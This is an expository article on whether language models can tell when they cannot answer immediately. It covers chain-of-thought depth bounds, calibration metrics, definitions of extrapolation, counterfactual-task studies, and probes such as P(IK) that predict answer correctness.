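# Whether language models know when they cannot answer at once: extrapolation, confidence, abstention and the effect of reasoning

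## Immediate answers, reasoned answers and how confidence is scored

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It can answer a question at once or write out intermediate steps first. Either way the answer may be wrong, and a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one. A hallucination is a plausible but false answer that a model presents as fact. Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, because of uncertainty or because something is wrong with the question. Whether a model hallucinates or abstains depends partly on whether it has information about which questions it can answer and whether that information affects its output.

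Four questions show how different the cases can be.

- What is the capital of France?
- What is 23 × 47 × 61 × 38?
- What is the birthday of a person whom few texts mention?
- What is [(1⊗2)⊗3] − [1⊗(2⊗3)], if nothing defines ⊗?

Almost any current model gets the capital right without any working. The product is 2,505,758, which few people could give at once but most could work out on paper. The birthday is also a definite date, but working on paper won't reveal it. The ⊗ question has no answer until someone defines the symbol.

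### The forward pass

Most language models are transformers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, set out the computation for the GPT-style variety. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds another that encodes the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step mixes into every position a weighted sum of information from that position and the ones before it, and a feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix. This gives a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

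p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

A forward pass is one run through the stack. If the prompt is "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris". The system picks the most probable token or draws one at random from the distribution, appends it to the text and starts another pass. Softmax probabilities always sum to one, so some token always comes next, whatever the prompt. The birthday question therefore also yields a distribution over continuations, and "I don't know" is only one of them.

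The number of layers does not change with the question, so the capital and the product get the same depth of computation per pass. A layer can do a great deal in parallel, such as combining many pairs of digits, but it cannot use a result that only a later layer will produce. As Li and colleagues put it, depth bounds the number of serial computations, which each need the result of the one before.

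Chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, loosens this bound. Once a model has written "23 × 47 = 1,081", those tokens are part of the input to every later pass, so the passes that multiply by 61 can use 1,081 from the first layer on instead of computing it again. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, answering directly, can compute only what shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute. With T written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Part of the gap between the two is proven, and part depends on widely held but unproved conjectures in complexity theory. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, collects results showing that chains add little if their length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, while chains that grow in proportion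 to the input are enough for much more.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on synthetic tasks. Modular addition, which a shallow network can do in parallel, needed no written steps. Shallow transformers could compose permutations, square a number repeatedly and evaluate a circuit when they wrote out the steps. Otherwise, they needed many more layers or failed.

These theorems concern how problems scale, so they cannot be used to predict where a particular commercial model will fail. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculates that a related theorem would limit three ordinary open models only at prompts of more than 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens. The evidence for prompts of normal length therefore has to be experimental. Kurtulush gave the models 800 school word problems from the GSM8K test set, once with room for only 32 tokens of output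 and once with room for 2,048 and an instruction to reason. The largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, directly answered 54% of the one-step problems correctly, 18% of those with four to six steps and 7% of those with seven or more. With written reasoning, it stayed above 90% throughout. The 7% figure is less certain than the 18% figure because it is based on only 14 problems, compared with 294.

When Kurtulush switched to versions of the problems with new names and numbers, the advantage of reasoning for the same model rose from 54 points to 60, so recall of published answers does not explain the difference. The experiment does not show how much of the benefit comes from the content of the steps and how much from the extra computation, since a transformer gains serial computation only by producing more tokens.

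### Models that reason by default

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, divide training into two stages. In pretraining, a base model learns the distribution of language in a large body of text. Post-training then refines it, for example into an assistant that follows instructions. In recent years, post-training has also produced reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, name OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples and describe chains in which the model tries alternatives, checks results and backtracks when an approach fails. One way to train such models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model receives a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct, for example by comparing a number with the known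 solution.

Reasoning effort is how much reasoning a model is allowed or instructed to write before it answers. OpenAI lets developers set it to values ranging from none and minimal up to max, depending on the model. Lower values save time and tokens. Some models don't let developers turn reasoning off. For example, OpenAI's *model guidance* for GPT-6.1 Sol starts the range at low, excluding none and minimal.

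Switching off the long reasoning also doesn't guarantee an immediate answer. Qwen3, an open model that Yoon and colleagues tested, has a non-thinking mode, which a developer activates by inserting an empty reasoning block. In that mode, the model can still write out its working in the reply. A test of immediate answers therefore also needs a short output limit or an instruction to give only the answer. Even then, an answer of several tokens takes several passes through the model, and the digits already written feed into the next ones, so the test removes only the written working.

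### The fast path and what can be missing

These tests check whether a model has a "fast path" to a question, a working term meaning that it can answer correctly without written reasoning. One model may have a fast path to 23 × 47 while another does not. A single correct answer is weak evidence of a fast path, particularly on multiple-choice tests, where random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

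A model may lack a fast path to an answer because it is missing a procedure, though it could still work the answer out in steps. Many models are in this position when asked for the product of four numbers. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small open models bare multiplication problems and limited their answers to ten tokens. Gemma-4-E2B got 40% right when both factors had two digits and 2.6% when both had three. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average. When its tens digit was wrong, that digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 93% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. Such a model computes part of the answer correctly and gets the rest wrong, so the error is hard to notice without redoing the multiplication.

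Shallow circuits for multiplication exist, and a small transformer can learn one, so limited depth does not account for all of this. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model on products of two four-digit numbers. At first each training example included the working. In the same format, 12 × 34 would appear as 48 plus 360, with the running sum 408, before the final answer. On each pass through the training data, they deleted more of the working, until only the problem and the answer remained. The model ended at 100% accuracy with no written steps. An identical model trained on problems and answers alone stayed below 1%, and so did one with twelve layers.

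With ordinary training, the model learned the outermost digits but not the middle ones, which depend on many digit pairs and on carries from earlier columns. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model had settled in a local optimum, a state that small adjustments do not improve. They also got perfect accuracy without written working in the training data, by adding a training signal that required the model to predict the running sum internally. So whether a model has a fast path depends on its training as well as its size, and a model without one may gain one if it is trained differently.

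The birthday is different because it is a missing fact, an arbitrary fact that the model did not learn and cannot derive. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A model cannot work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays or from the person's job or home town. More reasoning steps give the model more computation but no more information about the date.

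A fact that the model learned but fails to produce at once is harder to classify. Written reasoning can bring up related details that may help the model recall it. By the definitions above, the model is then missing a procedure, even though the question seems to test only recall. Outsiders rarely know what was in a model's training data, so they often cannot tell in advance whether the model lacks the fact or the procedure. A model can also lack both. For example, to give the day of the week on which an obscure person was born, it needs a date it does not have and a calculation it may need to write down.

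The ⊗ expression has a missing condition. Questions of this type omit something they need or rest on a false premise, so they have no answer as asked. Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, created this one by deleting the definition of a⊗b as a²/b from a problem. With the definition, the left bracket is 1/12, the right bracket is 3/4, and the answer is −2/3. If ⊗ meant addition, the answer would be 0, and if it meant ordinary division, −4/3. Reasoning can show that the definition is missing, but not which value is right.

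Comparing immediate with reasoned answers gives a rough idea of how often a missing procedure is the trouble. Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, had 15 models answer MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, in both ways. They split the change in accuracy into two parts:

gain from reasoning = share of questions corrected − share of questions spoiled

For Qwen 7B, reasoning turned wrong answers into right ones on 11.8% of all questions and right answers into wrong ones on 7.7%, a gain of about 4 points. For the much smaller Qwen 1.5B, the figures were 13.8% and 17.7%, a loss of about 4 points. The effect varied widely by subject. Averaged over the 15 models, reasoning added 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics but subtracted 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science. Yang and colleagues argue that reasoning caused the losses because it cannot fill gaps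 in knowledge and adds noise instead. That fits the distinction between a missing procedure and a missing fact, but subject averages are only rough evidence for it, because a history question can require inference and a mathematics question can depend on a theorem the model never learned.

### Scoring confidence

To flag the birthday and not the capital, a model needs a signal that differs between them. The usual candidate is confidence, the model's estimated probability that its answer is correct. Researchers can take the probabilities of the answer's tokens, sample many answers and count how often they agree, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. They can also ask the model for its stated confidence, which is the probability of being right that it gives in words or numbers. Token probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, so they can be low even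 when the model is confident of the answer. This can happen when a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris", which name the same city.

Confidence can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. For example, about 70% of the answers to which a calibrated model gives 0.7 are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues use three measures, which weigh these properties differently.

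Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin b it takes the distance between average confidence and actual accuracy, and it weights that distance by the number of answers n_b in the bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The Brier score has no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence c_i of each answer and its outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

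Brier = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

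Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Its scores depend on the confidence it attaches to them:

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on all ten answers | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 on all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on the six right answers, 0.1 on the four wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

If the model reports 0.9 confidence for every answer, it is overconfident. All the answers fall in one bin, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.30. Each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, with most of it coming from the four wrong answers.

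Lowering every confidence to 0.6 makes calibration perfect, with an ECE of zero, but doesn't help a user tell which four answers to distrust. Any confidence cut-off, such as one for declining to answer, would keep or drop all ten answers. AUROC reflects this, and so does the Brier score, which is still 0.24. A model could reach an ECE of zero this way without any information about individual questions, as long as its estimate of its overall success rate was right.

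Confidence of 0.9 on the right answers and 0.1 on the wrong ones is far more useful, since a cut-off at 0.5 would keep the six right answers and drop the four wrong ones. But its ECE is worse, at 0.10, because the confidence is 0.1 too low on the right answers and 0.1 too high on the wrong ones. The Brier score falls to 0.01 because every confidence is close to its outcome.

AUROC also has a limitation, since it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If the model gives 0.52 to each right answer and 0.51 to each wrong one, AUROC is still 1, though few readers would act on a difference of 0.01. With bins 0.1 wide, all ten answers fall in the same bin and ECE is a fairly low 0.084. With bins narrow enough to separate the two values, ECE would be 0.49. The Brier score is 0.242, slightly worse than the 0.240 from giving every answer a confidence of 0.6.

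Real models show a similar pattern. On the mathematics questions of SuperGPQA, a hard multiple-choice test, Yoon and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.681 for GLM-4-0414 and 0.633 for its reasoning counterpart, GLM-Z1-0414. But the reasoning model had the better Brier score, 0.216 against 0.256 (lower is better). They traced the high AUROC to the format of the test. Non-reasoning models tended to state 95% confidence when their result was among the options, and to pick the nearest option and state 85% when it was not. The difference between those two values is enough to rank many right answers above wrong ones, but 85% is a poor estimate of the chance that an option picked this way is correct.

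## What interpolation and extrapolation mean for a language model

Interpolation means answering a case that the training data cover, and extrapolation means answering one that they don't. A model could answer 23 × 47 at once because that product appeared in its training text or because it learned a way of multiplying. Only a way of multiplying would help with a product that never appeared. Telling whether a model is interpolating or extrapolating requires a definition of "cover", and the usual definitions disagree even about simple questions.

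### The convex hull

The geometric definition treats each training example as a point in space. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a new point as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training examples and as extrapolation otherwise.

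In one or two dimensions this definition matches ordinary usage, but in high dimensions almost every new point falls outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, an inner ball with 90% of the radius holds only 0.9¹⁰⁰ of the volume, or about 0.003%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the same definition and noted that a model of high-dimensional data must extrapolate even when new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

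Balestriero and colleagues found the same with photographs. They used a trained image network to turn each ImageNet picture into 512 numbers, then kept a few of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers per picture, 90% of the test pictures lay in the hull of the training pictures. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and to 1% with 30. Image classifiers still do well on test pictures, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not predict failure.

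The definition works no better for the running questions, because it can count the easy one as extrapolation and the hard one as interpolation. Language models represent text with vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a slight rewording of the question about France probably lies outside the hull. The product, written as the point (23, 47, 61, 38), lies well inside the hull of all products of four two-digit numbers, whether or not the model has a fast path to the answer.

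### The support of the training data

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs with a probability above zero. The question about the capital of France is surely in the support of any large body of text. The other cases depend on whether the support contains only the text people have written or all the text they could write. Few people have ever written 23 × 47 × 61 × 38, but anyone could. If the support contains everything people could write, almost nothing counts as extrapolation.

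Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, take the support to be the sequences observed in training, and they add a measure of distance from it. They define the extrapolation uncertainty of a class of models as

U(δ) = sup TV( P(·|x′), Q(·|x′) )

x′ ranges over all prompts within distance δ of the support, and P and Q range over all pairs of models in the class that make identical predictions everywhere on the support. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of next tokens. It is 0 if their predictions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. The supremum (sup) is in effect the largest value. At δ = 0, the case of interpolation, the uncertainty is zero, and it cannot fall as δ grows.

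The formula measures the worst disagreement, not the worst error. A class with only one model has an uncertainty of zero at every distance, even if that model is wrong about every new prompt. The definition also assumes a known support, a specified class of models and a sensible distance. One distance that Cen and colleagues suggest is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two token sequences differ. It can put 23 × 47 one token away from 23 × 48, which has a different answer, and many tokens away from a rewording that has the same answer.

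The choice also affects the remedy Cen and colleagues propose, which is to alter prompts at random, for example by inserting synonyms, in both training and use. They prove that this brings the uncertainty to zero if the alterations give every unfamiliar prompt the same mix of variants as some familiar one. The model then makes the same predictions for both prompts. That is useful when one prompt rewords the other, but if the unfamiliar prompt were 23 × 48 and the familiar one 23 × 47, the model would give the answer to 23 × 47 for both.

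### New combinations of familiar parts

Extrapolation can also mean handling a new combination of familiar parts. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) defines this precisely for expressions built from a finite set of values and a finite set of operations on them. An expression is either a single value or an operation applied to smaller expressions. A system has "structural generalization" if it evaluates every such expression correctly, however deeply nested. For example, if the values are true and false and the operations are *and*, *or* and *not*, a system that learned from short formulas would also have to evaluate arbitrarily long ones correctly.

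Multiplication of whole numbers does not strictly fit this definition, because there are infinitely many whole numbers, but the idea still applies. The product of four numbers is a new combination of multiplications that the model may be able to do one at a time. The capital of France is a single familiar part. No combination of familiar facts gives the birthday, and one part of the ⊗ expression has no meaning. This definition therefore separates the missing procedure from the missing fact and the missing condition, unlike the definitions based on the convex hull and the support.

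Its weakness is that it demands correctness at every depth. Wei points out that a lookup table could pass any finite test, so no benchmark score can prove that a model learned the rule. But a table that covered randomly chosen deep expressions would need far more entries than any training set could supply, so success on such a test is good evidence for a rule that works to about the depth tested. Wei also argues that transformers cannot learn such rules for unlimited depth, even with written reasoning. This argument depends on an unproved conjecture in complexity theory, and it does not establish the depth at which a given model would fail.

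### Why a good fit need not mean the right rule

Suppose a model gets every product in its training data right. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that such a model has no internal signal of whether it learned the rule or only fitted the region where it had data. Laid out step by step, the argument is:

1. Training adjusts a network according to its error on the training data.
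2. Many different functions fit those data about equally well and disagree elsewhere.
3. So the training error can be just as low for a network that fits only the training region as for one that has the rule.
4. On an unfamiliar input, the network performs the same kind of computation as on a familiar one and always returns an output, so the output need not show that anything has changed.
5. Nothing else in the network separates the two cases.

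The first four steps are hard to dispute. Rocha and colleagues do not argue for the fifth separately, but the conclusion depends on it, and most of the objections concern it.

Their example is the function f(x, y) = sin(x² + y²). Its value depends only on the distance r from the origin, so its peaks and troughs form rings. They trained networks on 1,200 points from a quarter of a ring, with r between 1 and 2.2, and tested them on points with r between 2.2 and 4. One network used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Another used sine units, which suit the target function.

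| Network | Training loss | Error at larger radii |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU units | 0.00029 | 2.33 |
| Sine units, over several runs | 0.0000025 to 0.000046 | 1.10 to 1.31 |

The sine networks fitted the training data roughly 6 to 100 times better, but their predictions outside the ring were still useless. The true values lie between −1 and 1, so always answering 0 would never be off by more than 1. The sine network that fitted the training data best was among the worst at larger radii.

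Rocha and colleagues contrast this with a program that searches through explicit formulas. It found sin(x² + y²), and its error at larger radii was about 10⁻¹⁶, the computer's rounding error. The fit to the training data also showed that the search had succeeded, since the winning formula fitted about thirty orders of magnitude better than the runner-up. When the researchers removed the sine from the program's list of operations, the best formula left a residual of 0.022, far more than a correct formula should leave on noise-free data. Recognising success this way depends on favourable conditions, which here were noise-free data and a list that included the sine.

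### Distance as a warning sign

In the ring example, distance from the training data is a poor guide to what the data determine, and so to which answers to distrust. The training points cover values of u = x² + y² = r² from 1 to 4.84, and the sine repeats every 2π, or about 6.28. At r = 3, u is 9, and 9 − 6.28 = 2.72 lies in the training range, so anyone who knows the period can get the answer from the training data. At r = 2.4, much closer to the ring, u is 5.76, and no shift by a whole number of periods brings it into the range.

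By this test, the training data determine the answer at 56.3% of the distant test points. These points are farther from the training data on average than the other distant points (1.16 against 0.82), so a detector based on distance wrongly gives them the stronger warning. Six separately trained networks also disagreed more on these points than on the others. This split assumes that only the period is known, and someone who knew the full formula could compute every point.

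The six networks were about equally wrong on both groups of distant points, with an average error above 4, so a detector that rejected all of these points would have been right to do so. The example therefore doesn't show that distance fails to predict a network's own errors. A particular network can get an answer wrong even when the data determine it, and a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know whether the network is likely to be right.

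In another experiment, Rocha and colleagues trained networks to predict 1/r². One set received only r, so direction could not affect their output. Their error was 0.046 at directions absent from training and 0.049 at familiar ones. Measuring distance from the training data would have flagged these good answers as risky. Ordinary networks tested on the same function at new radii had an average error of 2.42, but their disagreement was only 9% of their error. ReLU networks continue in a straight line beyond the last bend learned from the data, so they can all go wrong in the same way.

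### Objections to the "no internal signal" argument

Disagreement may still be a useful warning if it is between plausible rules rather than near-copies of one network. In Lei and Cooper's *Elicitation Matters* (2026), language models saw a few points of an unknown curve and predicted its value elsewhere without written reasoning. The researchers generated many curves through the same points and compared how far they spread apart with how uncertain the models were. With neutral prompts, the correlation was often weak or even negative. It improved when the prompt warned that the points did not identify a unique function, provided that the model predicted each value in a separate query. The models could therefore take the ambiguity into account, but often didn't without the warning. However, this ambiguity was in the prompt, and a model may find it harder to detect gaps in its training data.

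A network's internals can also contain evidence of the rule it learned that its training error does not reveal. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data: the string has equally many opening and closing brackets, or the brackets nest properly. The string ")(" satisfies only the first rule. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but on strings such as ")(" most followed one rule or the other. Their attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict which rule they followed. Step 5 is therefore false for these models. But the researchers knew the candidate rules and had many models to compare, and the experiment does not show that any model used these patterns to judge its own answers. Probes, which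 are classifiers trained on a model's activations, test more directly for information about correctness.

A language model also differs from a network fitted to one function. Its training text includes examples of people working out long products on paper and saying that they don't know someone's birthday. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then checks the model's own answers to many kinds of question. The model could learn from this training that certain kinds of answer tend to be wrong, which the ring network had no data to learn. Rocha and colleagues also restrict their claim of unbounded error growth to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers, which excludes the usual language model with its softmax. But a model's sense of which questions are hard is also fitted to data, so it may fail on a kind of question that the training did not include.

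### Altered tasks and rare answers

Companies seldom publish the training data for their commercial models, so researchers look for signs of extrapolation in the models' behaviour. One method is to change the rules of a familiar task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with 11 tasks. Models had to add in base 9, run a version of Python that counts list positions from 1, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. In base 9, 35 + 46 is 82, whereas in base 10 it is 81.

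A wrong answer might only mean that the model overlooked the changed rule, so Wu and colleagues added simple comprehension checks. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one, such as 40 after 38. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. This suggests that the models use a mixture of general procedures and procedures specific to the usual rules. The results do not show that the models fail outside their training data, because base 9 is not new and Wu and colleagues did not try to rule out that the training data contained such examples.

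Another method keeps the task the same and varies how probable the answer is. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding it takes the same steps whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a string of unrelated words. Yet *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) had found the same tendency in several tasks, including swapping each "a" or "the" with the word before it, and attributed it to training on next-word prediction, which favours probable text. A model that decodes only some of the letters reliably can guess the rest of an ordinary sentence, so a correct answer may not mean that the model can decode reliably.

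The effect was smaller in reasoning models but did not disappear. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It had little difficulty with rare versions of tasks, such as sorting a list into reverse alphabetical order, until the researchers made them harder by using words that all started with the same letter. When it formed acronyms from the second letters of words instead of the first, its accuracy stayed at 99.9% but it wrote far more reasoning. The extra reasoning reflected a difficulty that accuracy did not show, which is some evidence that models respond to unfamiliarity.

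*Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested prompts that spell out a strategy for the cipher. The prompts helped most with uncommon shifts, and they also improved weaker reasoning models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at low effort. This suggests that the models made some of the errors because they didn't apply a procedure they could follow. All these results concern models released by early 2025, so the percentages don't measure the error rates of current systems. Finding out whether the most recent reasoning models still do worse on improbable answers would require a new test with harder examples, since scores on easy ones may be too close to 100% to show a difference.

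### Written reasoning outside the training data

Researchers who train a model themselves know exactly what its training data contained. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply one operation after another, writing the intermediate string before the answer.

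The models got 100% of the full chains right on pairs of operations seen in training. When training included every pair except the letter move applied twice, they got 0.01% of that pair right. Their intermediate strings were always correct, but their final answers were nearly always wrong. A model might correctly turn APPLE into PPLEA and then apply the alphabet shift instead of a second letter move, as in a pair it had seen. Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to get back to four. Fine-tuning on some of the missing cases, about 0.015% of the data, quickly repaired the failure on new pairs. Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the same kind of data.

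Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a bound on how much the expected test loss can exceed the training loss. The bound is 2B times the total variation distance between training and test data, plus a sampling term, where B is the largest possible loss. But if the test cases never occur in training, that distance is 1, and the bound allows a loss of 2B, which rules nothing out because the loss can't exceed B. The conclusion therefore depends on the experiments. These use only two operations, which form four ordered pairs, so a model can easily learn each pair separately.

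Later experiments with more varied training gave different results. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing and rotating them. In one test they left an operation out of all the longer training chains, so it appeared in training only on its own. They then tested the model on chains of up to nine steps, though the longest in training had five. With reversal left out, the model got 87% of the nine-step chains right with written steps and 6% without them. For duplication, the hardest of the five operations, the figures were 67% and 3%.

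The model also needs practice combining steps. It got only 22% of nine-step chains right after training on single steps alone, compared with 79% after training on three-step chains. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues changed the written steps so that they no longer repeated the current string and the remaining operations. Average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%. Written reasoning does not always help with new cases. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), training with written steps raised accuracy on unfamiliar sorting problems from 18% to 92% and helped with composition tasks, but on another task models failed with or without written steps.

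Liang and colleagues explain the successes by noting that a question can be new as a whole while each step towards its answer is familiar. They prove that the error on the whole question is at most the sum of the errors on the steps, times a factor that depends on the length of each step but not on the number of steps. Small errors can still accumulate. If each step is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of nine steps is right only 83% of the time. Their explanation also makes the idea of a missing procedure more exact. The model has no procedure for finding the product of four numbers at once, but it may have one for each step of the working.

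### When the training data are unknown

For a commercial model, an outsider cannot compute the convex hull or the support, because both require the training examples. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their own measure. The definition based on new combinations is the only one of the three that an outsider can apply, at least in part. The tester first checks that the model can do each part on its own, then draws combinations at random from a set too large for training to have covered. For example, there are 90⁸ (about 4 quadrillion) ordered ways to choose eight two-digit factors, so a random choice has almost certainly never appeared in print.

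Such a test shows that the particular question is new, but the tester doesn't know whether the kind of question is, because the developer may have trained the model on millions of other products of eight factors. A correct answer therefore shows that the model did not simply recall the product, but not how far beyond its training the method would work.

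## What a model's internal state shows before it answers

Some developers publish their models' weights, so even people who can't see the training data can run such a model on a question and record its activations, the vectors that each layer computes. The model computes the activations for the question before it writes any of its answer. An internal signal is information in these activations about whether the answer is likely to be right. If the signal were clear for the birthday question, a system could decline to answer or look up the date.

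### Familiarity, knowledge and correctness

A signal that separates right answers from wrong ones may track whether a name or topic is familiar, whether the model knows the answer, or whether the answer it is about to give is right. These agree for most questions, but they differ when a question asks for an obscure detail about a famous person, such as the name of Marie Curie's first landlady in Paris. Any large model's training data includes a great deal about Curie, but if it never mentions the landlady, Curie's name will be familiar even though the model doesn't know the answer.

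| Question | Familiar name or topic? | Does the model know the answer? | Is its answer likely to be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What was the name of Marie Curie's first landlady in Paris? | Yes | No | No |
| In which country was a certain little-known American basketball player born? | No | No | Yes, since "the United States" is a good guess |

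A model can also know an answer and still get it wrong, for instance when random sampling picks an unlikely token.

Suppose researchers test a signal only on questions about capital cities and the birthdays of obscure people. Familiarity, knowledge and correctness are all high for the capitals and low for the birthdays, so even a perfect AUROC would not show which of the three the signal tracks.

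### How researchers train and test a probe

To build a probe that predicts from a model's activations whether its answers are right, researchers typically take these steps:

1. They have the model answer a large set of questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. For each question, they record the activation vector h at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the prompt.
3. They fit a logistic regression, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), choosing the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The model itself does not change.
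4. They compute p for new questions and score it, usually by AUROC.

A probe applied at the last token of the prompt can use only what the model computed from the question, while one at a token inside the answer can also use what the model has written so far.

A probe's high score can be misleading. If researchers try every layer and report the one that does best on the test questions, the score is too high, so they should choose the layer using separate data. New questions from the same dataset resemble the training questions, so a stricter test uses another dataset. The probe may also have picked up something simple, such as prompt length, which researchers can check by fitting a classifier to the simple features alone. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes.

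### P(True) and P(IK)

The influential early study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. One of its measures, P(True), rates an answer the model has already produced. The researchers sample an answer, show it to the model with the question, and ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A).

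Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples helped, mainly by improving calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped on tasks with short answers. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right substantially more often than answers overall.

P(True) needs an answer to rate, so it comes too late to decide whether to answer at all. For that, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK), short for "I know", which estimates from the question alone the probability that the model will answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". The training loss for that question is

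−20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 2/3, the model's actual success rate. "Knowing" in this sense includes lucky guessing. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, where a model that picks numbers at random succeeds about three times in four.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" fine-tuned the whole model to predict P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer, so the resulting predictor is not a probe in the strict sense. The results show what a model can learn to predict about its own success, which may be more than its activations contained before fine-tuning.

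The table gives the results for the 52-billion-parameter model after training P(IK) on trivia alone and after training it on the first four tasks together.

| Task | Trained on trivia: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
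| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

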